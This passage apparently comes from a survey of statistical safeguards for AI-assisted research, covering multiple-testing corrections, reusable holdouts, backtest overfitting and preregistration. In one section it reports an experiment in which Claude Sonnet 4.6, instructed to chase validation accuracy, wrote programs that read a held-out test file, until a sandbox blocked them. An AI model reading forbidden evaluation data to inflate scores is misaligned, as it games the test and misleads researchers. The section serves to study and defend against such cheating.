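The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. Two results pass. A test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 0.5% chance of passing, so ten such tests have at most a 5% chance of producing one or more false positives.

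Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Here the fourth p-value fails, so three results pass. Holm limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, as Bonferroni does, and never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate instead. It starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is no greater than 0.05 × rank/10, then keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. The sixth smallest is the first to qualify, so the fifth result passes even though it misses its own limit. If none of the ten effects existed, about 0.29 of the p-values would fall below 0.029 on average. Six did, so roughly 0.29/6, or 5%, of those six are likely to be false.

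The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid however the tests depend on one another, but they are stricter than necessary when tests overlap. For example, if a researcher ran ten copies of the same test and wanted to limit the chance of a false positive to 5%, Bonferroni would limit it to 0.5%.

The usual proof that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Under the worst possible dependence, the FDR for ten tests could reach 2.9 times the target, or about 15%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which Suchak and colleagues used on the depression papers, divides every limit by that factor. On this list it keeps only one result, fewer than Bonferroni does.

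Dependence between tests also makes the number of false positives in a batch harder to predict, because tests of related trading strategies tend to produce false positives together. *Thousands of Alpha Tests* (Giglio, Liao and Xiu, 2021) adapts multiple testing to this problem in finance, using a method that allows for omitted factors and missing data.

### One hurdle for a whole field

These corrections need the full list of p-values, which journal readers never see. Some researchers have therefore proposed a single, stricter significance threshold for everyone.

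Harvey and colleagues proposed a threshold of t = 3 for return predictors, which is equivalent to a p-value of 0.0027. If the 316 factors in their census were the only ones anyone had tested, a Bonferroni correction would require a t-statistic of about 3.8. Their threshold of 3 comes from a framework that accounts for correlation between tests and for unpublished tests.

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed a threshold of p < 0.005 for new discoveries in any field that uses 0.05. Results between the two values would count as suggestive. With a prior of 10% and 80% power, this change would cut the share of significant findings that are false from 36% to about 5%. Keeping power at 80% would require samples about 70% larger. If samples stayed the same size, power would fall to 50% and the false share would be about 8%.

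Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2020) tried to base the threshold on the strategies researchers could have tested, including those that no journal would publish. They generated about two million trading strategies from real data and derived thresholds of 3.8 for alpha and 3.4 for regressions across companies. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, developed a method that accounts for dependence and selective publication without assuming a total number of tests. They conclude that the threshold should be at least 3.0, which is compatible with the stricter thresholds from the two million strategies.

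A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it does not rise when an agent runs more tests. A worthless signal passes t = 3 in either direction about once in 370 independent tests. At Miao and colleagues' price of 1.6 cents per specification, finding one such false positive would cost about $6 on average, compared with about $110 at t = 3.8.

### Turning a t-statistic into a probability

A threshold does not tell the reader how likely a particular finding is to be true. In 2017 Campbell Harvey recommended the minimum Bayes factor as a way to estimate this. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The minimum version compares the null hypothesis with whichever alternative fits the data best:

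MBF = exp(−t²/2)

Multiplying it by the prior odds that the effect does not exist gives the lowest odds of that after seeing the data.

For the inventory strategy's t-statistic of 2.2, the factor is exp(−2.42), or 0.089. If one such strategy in ten is real, the prior odds against it are 9 to 1. The new odds are 9 × 0.089, or 0.80, so there is at least a 44% chance that the pattern does not exist, even though the p-value is 0.03.

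A t-statistic of 3 lowers that chance to 9%. But if only one strategy in a hundred is real, the same t-statistic leaves a 52% chance that the pattern is false. Lowering the chance to 5% requires a t-statistic of at least 3.2 with the first prior and at least 3.9 with the second.

The calculation makes the prior explicit, so two readers can see where they disagree. Researchers still need to count attempts, because the formula treats a t-statistic as the result of a single test. If a t-statistic of 3 was the best of a hundred specifications for one hypothesis, the formula will overstate the evidence.

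### Researchers who keep testing

A significance threshold that corrects for five attempts fails if the researcher responds by making ten. In *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2024) calculated a threshold that accounts for this response. In their model, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, a researcher repeatedly collects and tests a fresh dataset until the result is significant or she runs out of time. She then reports her best result.

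McCloskey and Michaillat estimated how often researchers complete an attempt from records of what happened to real studies. Their rule of thumb is to divide the intended significance level by five, which raises the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level from 1.96 to 2.57.

The figures imply that researchers have roughly an 80% chance of completing each further attempt before the deadline. With the usual threshold of 1.96, about 21% of those studying a non-existent effect would eventually report a significant result. Raising the threshold to 2.57 would reduce that share to 5%, while increasing the average number of attempts from about four to five.

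If the attempts use overlapping data or different specifications of the same data, this threshold still keeps the error rate below 5%. But the estimate of five attempts comes from human studies, mainly in medicine and social science. An agent that had a 99% chance of completing each attempt would make about 95 attempts on average, and the same formula would require a t-statistic of about 3.5. With a 99.9% chance, the threshold would be about 4.0.

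### An error budget for continuous testing

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't be applied until all the p-values are available. An agent that proposes hypotheses continuously needs a decision after each test, because that decision determines what it does next. Online methods make this possible by giving the agent an error budget, which shrinks with each test and is partly restored by each discovery.

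Sargsyan built a system around one such method, LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". The threshold for test number t is:

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the initial budget, and the sum runs over the times τ of all earlier discoveries. The weights γ₁, γ₂, … decline over time and sum to at most 1. The first term allocates the initial budget gradually. The second allocates the budget the agent has gained from discoveries, with the largest share going to the test immediately after each one.

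Sargsyan illustrates the method with an agent trying five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The example uses a target of 0.05, an initial budget of 0.005, and invented p-values.

| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fit a flexible curved boundary | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescale the inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
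| 3 | Adjust the penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Fit a polynomial boundary | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Drop the less useful inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first two weights are 0.0535 and 0.0116. The first threshold is therefore 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The discovery adds 0.045 × 0.0535 to the next threshold, which becomes 0.00247. Rescaling the inputs would have passed at 0.05 but fails at this threshold. An agent that had found nothing in 99 tests would face a threshold of about 0.000002 on the hundredth, equivalent to a t-statistic of about 4.7.

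The system's code makes it impossible to run a test through it without updating the budget. Sargsyan also proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the method keeps the expected number of false discoveries below 5% of the expected number of discoveries (with zero discoveries counted as one). This is slightly different from the FDR, which is the share of discoveries that are false, averaged across batches. For thresholds that respond to earlier discoveries, the FDR guarantee comes from the statisticians who invented LORD. It requires valid p-values, and the p-values for non-existent effects must be independent of the rest.

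Sargsyan then applied LORD to the earlier simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of which were true. The uncorrected and LORD rows below are averages over 100 runs. The other rows come from applying each rule to the same p-value distributions.

| Rule | True findings, out of 200 | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| p < 0.005 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| t above 3 | 82 | 5 | 6% |
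| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% target | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |
| LORD, 5% target | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | about 0.05 | 0.1% |

LORD kept the share of false discoveries well below its target, but it found less than half as many true effects as uncorrected testing. It also found fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg, partly because it had to test each hypothesis before the results for later ones were available.

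The fixed threshold of t = 3 does almost as well as Benjamini–Hochberg here, but only because one hypothesis in ten is true. If the share were one in a hundred, 39% of the findings with t-statistics above 3 would be false. Benjamini–Hochberg would still meet its 5% target by tightening its threshold, but it would find only about 5 of the 20 true effects. AI research assistants may lower the share of tested hypotheses that are true by making testing easier.

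The shares in the table are averages over strong and weak findings. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao recommend also reporting the local false discovery rate, the probability that a finding with a given t-statistic is false. In Sargsyan's simulation, about 6% of findings above t = 3 would be false, but a finding that only just reached 3 would have a 28% chance of being false.

### E-values and POPPER

Another way to keep testing is to accumulate evidence about one hypothesis across several experiments. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that does this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against the null.

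*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains an e-value as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with $1 and bets everything she has on each experiment. If the null is true, the bets are fair at best, so her chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. She can therefore stop whenever she likes and reject the null if she has at least $10, with a false positive rate of at most 10%. For a rate of at most 5%, she would need $20.

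POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and then multiplies the e-values together. The published example tests the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The example matches κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p.

| Round | Test proposed by the agent | p-value | Running e-value |
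|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70's protein physically interact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | no result | not given |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

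The fourth p-value gives an e-value of about 23, and 2.67 × 23 is about 61. The published total is half that, so the program apparently assigned the failed third test a p-value of 1. The total still exceeds 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

This flexibility makes each result count for less. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the gambler's money by only 2.2, and a single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to turn $1 into $20.

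Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns of data so that no real relationships remained. With a target of 10%, POPPER accepted false hypotheses 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the time on three benchmarks, and it accepted 58 to 64% of true ones. When the team replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, the false positive rates were 17 to 31%. On one benchmark, nine computational biologists had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took nearly ten times as long.

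The guarantee also requires the null hypothesis of every smaller test to be true if the main hypothesis, that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, is false. The second test in the example may break this rule, because the activity of two genes that are both active in immune cells will rise and fall together across tissues even if neither regulates the other. Shuffling the data removes this correlation along with any real effect, so the error rates measured on shuffled data may be lower than those on real data.

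POPPER uses a second model to screen out irrelevant tests. Without it, the false positive rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. The screening model rated 85% of a sample of proposals strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

If 10% of the hypotheses POPPER tested were true and its power were 60%, a 10% false positive rate would mean that 60% of the hypotheses it accepted were false. Controlling this share, the false discovery rate (FDR), takes a further step, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

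Madras and colleagues take that step with e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With K hypotheses, it keeps the k largest e-values if the smallest of them is at least K/(kα). For example, to keep 50 findings out of 1,000 with a target of α = 10%, each would need an e-value of at least 200. Unlike ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH is valid under any dependence between the hypotheses.

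One test of e-BH used AI agents that looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing too many orange cats. Without correction, 40 to 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false, depending on the method. Adding e-BH brought the false share close to the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. The agents had a great advantage over finance researchers because they could always get new data by querying the model again.

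### Counting the tests

All of these methods except the fixed hurdles require a record of what the researcher tried, or at least every result for the hypothesis in question. *Backtesting* acknowledges that an investor must assume how many tests were previously run in order to correct a strategy's p-value. A rough count is often good enough. For the 365 tests that Liu and colleagues recorded, the Bonferroni correction requires a t-statistic of 3.8. If the true number were ten times larger, the requirement would rise only to 4.3.

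The choice of correction made little difference in that experiment. Of the 38 leading signals, Bonferroni kept 24, Benjamini–Yekutieli kept 30, and a Bayesian test with a sceptical prior kept 28.

Correcting for multiple tests can't help if a researcher runs a thousand tests and records only one. Automatic counting works only if every test goes through the counter. An agent could explore a dataset, find the strongest pattern and submit only that one for an official test on the same data. A stricter threshold also gives people a reason to search longer.

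Corrections applied honestly can also fail when people publish reports selectively. Suppose 100 agents each test ten non-existent effects and apply Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% target. About five of them will report a discovery. Each agent has controlled its false discovery rate correctly, because 95% of such searches produce no discoveries. But if only those five agents write papers, every discovery in the papers is false.

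### Invalid p-values

Corrections work only if the original p-values are right. In Sargsyan's real trial of the five wine-classification ideas, an earlier version of the system compared each idea with the existing program on 30 overlapping splits of the same data and wrongly treated these as 30 independent observations. The resulting p-values were invalid, yet three ideas had values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's strict thresholds.

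With a valid test on separate data for each idea, the p-values ranged from 0.125 to 1, and none passed. When Sargsyan applied the two tests to programs that were equally good, the faulty test gave a false positive 37% of the time at the 0.05 level, compared with 4.9% for the valid test.

A stricter threshold does little to prevent this kind of error, which also affected OpenScientist's tau study. If the standard error is several times too small, the t-statistic may exceed any reasonable threshold.

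The false positive rate also depends on the model running the tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's rate was 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another, although the formula for combining the evidence was the same. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of the errors they analyzed came from misinterpreted p-values, the most common cause, and 17% came from tests that did not follow from the main hypothesis. These models are now old, and current ones should make fewer such mistakes, but the guarantee still depends on the agent using statistics correctly.

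### True effects that fail

Strict thresholds also reject real effects. If the inventory strategy's true return is 0.4% a month, its chance of passing with 40 years of data falls from 59% at the usual threshold to 21% at t = 3 and 5% at t = 3.8. At t = 3, the strategy would need about 87 years of data to have a 59% chance of passing.

The estimates that pass will be too high. To reach t = 3 with 40 years of data, the strategy's measured return must be at least 0.55% a month, which is over a third more than its true return.

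In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, Harvey and Liu (2020) argue that researchers should choose a significance threshold by weighing false discoveries against missed ones. They first assume that some share of strategies is real. They resample the historical months to decide which strategies to treat as real and how much these earn, then set the average return of the rest to zero. They resample this artificial history many times to estimate how many real strategies a threshold would miss and how many worthless ones it would accept. An investor who considers a false discovery five times as costly as a missed one can choose the threshold accordingly.

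Harvey and Liu applied this method to Fama and French's influential test of whether any mutual fund managers have skill. They found that the test would often detect no skill even if a substantial fraction of funds truly outperformed. A negative result from the test is therefore weak evidence that no managers have skill.

How much this loss matters depends on how easily findings can be retested. In Sargsyan's simulation, replacing the 0.05 threshold with Benjamini–Hochberg removes 86 false findings but also 49 true ones. A laboratory that can repeat an experiment for a few dollars might reasonably keep the loose threshold and retest all 218 findings. A researcher studying annual stock returns would have to wait decades to do the same.

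## Holdout data, fresh data and the effect of repeated use

A researcher who can't easily collect new data can set aside some of the existing data as a holdout before the search begins. A single test on the holdout is valid however long the search was, so nobody needs to count the hypotheses the agent tried. This protection weakens once the agent sees holdout results and uses them to decide what to try next.

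### One test on untouched data

Suppose an agent tries 10,000 signals on 20 years of stock returns and picks the one with the highest t-statistic. If the signals are all worthless and independent, that t-statistic will be about 3.9. The researcher then tests the chosen signal once on another 20 years of returns that the agent has never seen. Luck in the first period produced the high t-statistic, and that luck does not carry over to the second. The signal therefore has the same 5% chance of passing at the 0.05 level as any other worthless signal, whether the agent tried 10,000 signals or ten million.

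Holding out data reduces statistical power. Reserving half of a 40-year history cuts the chance of detecting the inventory strategy from 59% to 34%, or to 46% if the researcher uses a one-sided test because the search has already fixed the direction.

The final test also needs a correction of its own if many agents submit signals for it.

### Learning from the holdout

Now suppose the agent sees its holdout score after each attempt and can try again. It has to say which of 1,000 companies beat the market in a past year, and its rules are coin tosses. A random rule will be right about 500 times, give or take 16. The agent submits 100 random rules, keeps the 50 or so that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each company.

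The rules it keeps are right about 51.3% of the time on the holdout by luck alone. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 57%, but on new companies the vote would be right half the time.

| Rules submitted | Holdout score of the best single rule | Holdout score of the vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

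The usual corrections do not catch this. A Bonferroni correction for about 100 tests requires a result at least 3.5 standard errors above chance, and the vote of 50 rules is about 4.5 above. The correction assumes that the agent chose every rule before seeing any scores, but the agent built the last rule from the scores of the others. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would hardly help, because chance differences between rules are usually larger than one percentage point.

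The same thing can happen to a careful analyst. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst picked the variables most correlated with the outcome in the training data, kept those that showed a similar correlation in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored more than 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst used the holdout only to double-check each variable, which many researchers would consider good practice.

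### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout.

1. The researcher splits the data at random. The agent can explore the training data freely but can query the holdout only through the program.
2. The agent submits a question about an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases that a rule predicts correctly.
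3. The program calculates the answer on both sets. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training answer.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

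If a rule is right 58% of the time on the training data and 56% on the holdout, the program returns 58%. If the rule scores 63% and 50%, the program might return 50.7% and reduce the budget by one. Unlike the error budget in LORD, this budget shrinks only when the two scores are too far apart.

In the coin-toss example, most random rules' scores would differ by at most four points between two sets of 1,000 companies, so the agent would usually get back the training score. That score contains no information about which rules were lucky on the holdout.

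The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O]

When ε is small, no single record has much influence on the answers, so an agent that sees only the answers cannot fit its next question closely to the quirks of individual records. The team's overview, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, gives the resulting guarantee. If an agent chooses a question using an ε-differentially private procedure, the chance that the average in the data differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.03, this upper bound is about 0.07%.

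The number of questions a dataset can support depends on how the agent chooses them and how the program answers.

| Procedure | Questions that n records can support |
|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | Grows exponentially with n |
| Questions depend on earlier exact answers | Grows in proportion to n |
| The same, with noise added to every answer | Grows roughly with n² |
| Thresholdout | Grows exponentially with n, if fewer than about n² questions fail the check |

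Doubling the number of records therefore roughly doubles the number of adaptive questions the data can support when answers are exact, and quadruples it when they are noisy. *The Generic Holdout* states that the reusable holdout allows only quadratically many questions, but in Dwork and colleagues' theorem that limit applies to failed checks.

Despite these growth rates, the theorem can require a lot of data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten failed checks, a maximum error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it requires about 29,000 independent records, leaving out an unspecified constant factor. Forty years of monthly returns provide 480, and they are not fully independent. Dwork and colleagues' simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, but Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% score. In a second simulation, with 20 weakly informative variables, the analyst still found a good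 classifier.

A simpler option is to report only "pass" or "fail" for each test on the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same team, explains why this limits overfitting to the holdout. Ten such results have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they can lead the agent to at most 1,024 final hypotheses. A final test at a threshold of 0.05/1,024, equivalent to a t-statistic of about 4.1, keeps the false positive rate below 5%. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a related idea to the public rankings in machine-learning competitions, changing a team's score only when a new submission beats its previous best by a clear margin.

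### Test sets that survived heavy use

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, usually without any of these protections. To check how much harm this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran a decade's worth of models on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as they could.

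Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest models lost the least. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them after years of feedback from the old test sets. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

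Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they almost exactly recovered the original ImageNet scores. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that tuning on the test set had not caused overfitting.

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set into a public part, which gives entrants a score after every submission, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and found little or no sign of overfitting in most competitions. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage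 point of accuracy.

### Why stock returns may be different

In image tests, the real differences between models are large compared with the noise. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a model's accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would look about half a point better than it is. Accuracy rose by 26 points from AlexNet, a 2012 model, to the best model that Recht and colleagues tested.

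In finance, the noise is about as large as the signal. The inventory strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.35, and the standard error over a ten-year holdout is 0.32. The best of 100 worthless strategies would have a ratio of about 0.8 on that holdout by chance, so an agent that kept the top scorer would usually pick a worthless strategy over one as good as the inventory strategy.

The exceptions on Kaggle also resemble financial data. One had only 209 examples in each part of the test set. The organisers of another, on decoding brain activity, divided the recordings by person instead of at random. A holdout of recent returns is likewise small and comes from a different period, when investors may already have eliminated a real pattern by trading on it. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether reuse does more harm when the task is to predict a number, such as a return, instead of a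 category.

Kaggle entrants also had an incentive not to chase the public score, because they knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. An agent whose only goal is a high score on the holdout has no such incentive.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

With so little data, researchers are reluctant to use a holdout only once. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu devised a method that repeatedly divides the same history to estimate how well a selection process works. They called the result the probability of backtest overfitting.

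1. Put the returns of every strategy tried into a table, with one column per strategy, and cut the history into 16 blocks of equal length.
2. Choose eight blocks as the search half and use the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each division, find the strategy that did best in the search half and see where it ranks among all the strategies in the test half.
4. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which that winner does no better than the median strategy in the test half.

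If the winner finishes in the bottom half in 7,722 of the 12,870 divisions, the probability is 60%. When all the strategies are worthless and equally volatile, the expected figure is 50%, since winning in one half doesn't predict performance in the other. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* notes that the two halves are always the same length, which makes their results comparable. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, the table has a column for every strategy in the AI search's ledger, so the agent can't leave out its failures.

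The measure compares the winner with the other candidates, not with zero, so it is easy to misread. The probability could be close to zero if an agent tries 99 terrible strategies and one that breaks even, and close to 50% if it tries 100 almost identical profitable strategies. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that the method applies only to choosing one strategy from several. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes a companion measure, the probability that the winner loses money in the test half. It also criticises the method for neglecting the strong correlation between the many overlapping test halves.

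Adaptive agents create a more serious problem. An agent that has seen results for the whole history can combine 100 worthless signals, each used in the direction that happened to work. The combination will do well in both halves of almost every division, so the estimated probability of overfitting will be close to zero for a worthless strategy. The method can detect poor selection among finished strategies, but not luck that an agent built into a strategy by using all the data.

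### Keeping the holdout away from the agent

Telling an AI not to look at the holdout may not be enough. Sargsyan tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs to improve a model, and telling it exactly where the validation file was. Claude received either ordinary instructions or instructions that rewarded only validation accuracy and told it to load any test data it could find. Sargsyan collected 50 programs under each set of instructions on each of two datasets, then monitored which files they opened.

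No program written under ordinary instructions tried to read the file, but every working program written under instructions to look for the data tried and succeeded. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment without the file, and every attempt to read it failed. The test shows that the sandbox works, but not how often agents cheat without encouragement, since half of the programs came from a model told to look for the data. Sargsyan has not yet built the sandbox into the main research system.

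That system also gives every hypothesis its own validation data, so results from one test cannot contaminate the next. This is simpler than adding noise and needs fewer assumptions, but it uses up data quickly. In a demonstration with 6,000 data points, each of five hypotheses had about 720 held-out examples, and the system correctly identified the three real improvements and rejected the other two. If a finance researcher divided 40 years of returns among five hypotheses, each would get eight years, and a test would detect a real return of 0.4% a month only about one time in six.

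### A logged search with a final holdout

Shin's experiment at the Philadelphia Fed had an even stronger barrier, because nobody assembled the holdout until the search was over. The agent's task was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into a single forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Each of the three logged searches used only data up to the end of 2016.

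Shin then scored the final method from each search once on data from 2017 to 2025. The table gives forecast errors relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Attempts | Error on search data | Error on holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

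All three methods beat the simple average on the search data, but only two did so on the holdout. Run 2's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%. Run 3, which had beaten Run 1 during the search, did worse than the simple average on the holdout. Without the holdout, an economist would have had no reason to suspect Run 3 in particular.

The two successes are encouraging but uncertain, because the holdout has only 36 quarters and the one-sided p-values for Runs 1 and 2 are 0.18 and 0.13. Run 2 was the best on the search data as well, so a researcher who had planned to test only the leading method would have chosen it.

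The holdout also tested whatever the agent ended up building. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others, although the instructions also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. Run 2 gradually moved to a different approach, which ranks the forecasters and corrects their biases, so its success is only weak evidence about the method Shin wanted to tune.

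### What the model already knows

Withholding a data file from a language model does not remove what the model learned in training. If its training text runs up to 2025, that text covers the pandemic, the rise in inflation and which investments did well. When a researcher asks the model to design a strategy using data up to 2016 and then tests the strategy on the following years, the strategy may already reflect those years. This can happen even if the model cannot reproduce any prices. For example, training text about the success of technology companies could lead it to propose a signal that favours heavy research spending.

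Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu measured this kind of memory in *The Memorization Problem*. They found that language models could recall the exact values of some economic and financial data from before their training cutoff, though unevenly across dates and types of data. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not reliably stop it from using that information. Removing names was also weak protection, because the models could often work them out from a few clues.

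When a model can accurately recall old data, a good result on an old holdout may come from memory or from a method that works, though accurate recall does not prove that memory produced any particular trading signal or forecasting method. Shin acknowledges this and calls the holdout results a guardrail, not proof. Sargsyan's sandbox has a similar gap, since one of the test datasets comes with a standard software library and a program could have loaded it from there, though none did.

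The surest solution is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, but for a recent model there may be only a year of it or less. A test on one year of returns would detect the inventory strategy about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would pass a worthless strategy. An older model leaves a longer period to test on but may be a worse researcher.

### Negative controls

Running the agent on data with any real effect removed, as a negative control, measures the false positive rate directly. If the agent reports a finding in 30 of 100 shuffled datasets, the procedure's false positive rate is about 30%, regardless of the p-values it reports.

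Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that the control must include the whole procedure, from the first exploration to the choice of what to report. Liu and colleagues' shuffling tests did not include all of it. Repeating a complete search a hundred times was once impractical, but at Miao and colleagues' price of $1.68 per run, it would cost $168. If none of the hundred runs produced a finding, the researcher could be 95% confident that the true rate of findings was below about 3%.

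A good control can be hard to build. As with POPPER, shuffling can remove ordinary correlations along with any real effect and make the procedure look safer than it is. Kamitani and Shirakawa also note that the result depends on the setting. A medical procedure may have a low error rate on new scans from the same patients and a much higher one on scans from another hospital's patients.

Shuffled-data controls also don't detect contamination from a model's memory. Memory of which signals worked doesn't help a model on shuffled data, so its false positive rate there could be 5% even if memory had contaminated its results on the real data.

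### New measurements

New data can address both problems, because neither the search nor the model's training could have used them. Fa and Culjak argue that findings from AI agents in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that a single highly significant experiment is not enough, and call for repeated, independent tests. They also expect agents with access to automated laboratories to design and run some of these experiments. They do not measure how often agents' findings replicate.

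A replication needs new data as well as a new team, so one laboratory that recruits new participants adds more evidence than five that reanalyse the same health survey.

Fresh data can take months or decades to collect. Researchers can retest the memory-training app on another 400 pupils within a school year. An economist would need about 65 years of new returns for an 80% chance of confirming the inventory strategy at the 0.05 level. Data from other countries or earlier periods could help sooner, but other researchers may already have searched them, and the model may have been trained on the results.

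Testing a group of findings together can be much quicker than testing each one separately. Suppose an agent has produced 38 real signals, each as strong as the inventory strategy, with correlations of 0.1 between them. An investor who held them all in equal amounts would have an 80% chance of a significant result after about eight years. If half the signals were worthless, reaching the same chance would take about 32 years. The test could show that the agent's signals predict returns on average long before anyone could tell which ones do.

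## Preregistration

New data protect against false discoveries only if the researcher has already decided what to test. If she can still choose the outcome, the sample or the model after seeing the new results, she is searching again. Preregistration is a dated public record of the hypothesis and analysis plan, made before the researcher sees the results. Readers can use it to check whether the paper reports the test she planned.

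### What each kind of commitment fixes

Suppose the inventor of the memory-training app plans a second trial. A basic registry entry might say only that she will recruit 400 pupils and measure "exam performance". She could still drop pupils who missed lessons, adjust for last year's marks or report mathematics alone.

A pre-analysis plan rules out these choices. It might commit her to comparing total marks in the June exam, analysing every pupil in the group she assigned them to, and using a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level. She can still run other analyses, but she has to label them as exploratory.

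In a registered report, a researcher submits her plan to a journal before collecting data, and reviewers judge the question and the methods. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as she follows the plan.

Psychologists usually take preregistration to include a full analysis plan. In economics, the main registry for randomised trials makes the plan optional, and only about half of researchers attach one.

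### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance of publication, but all 25 later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin counted a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the later ones (8%).

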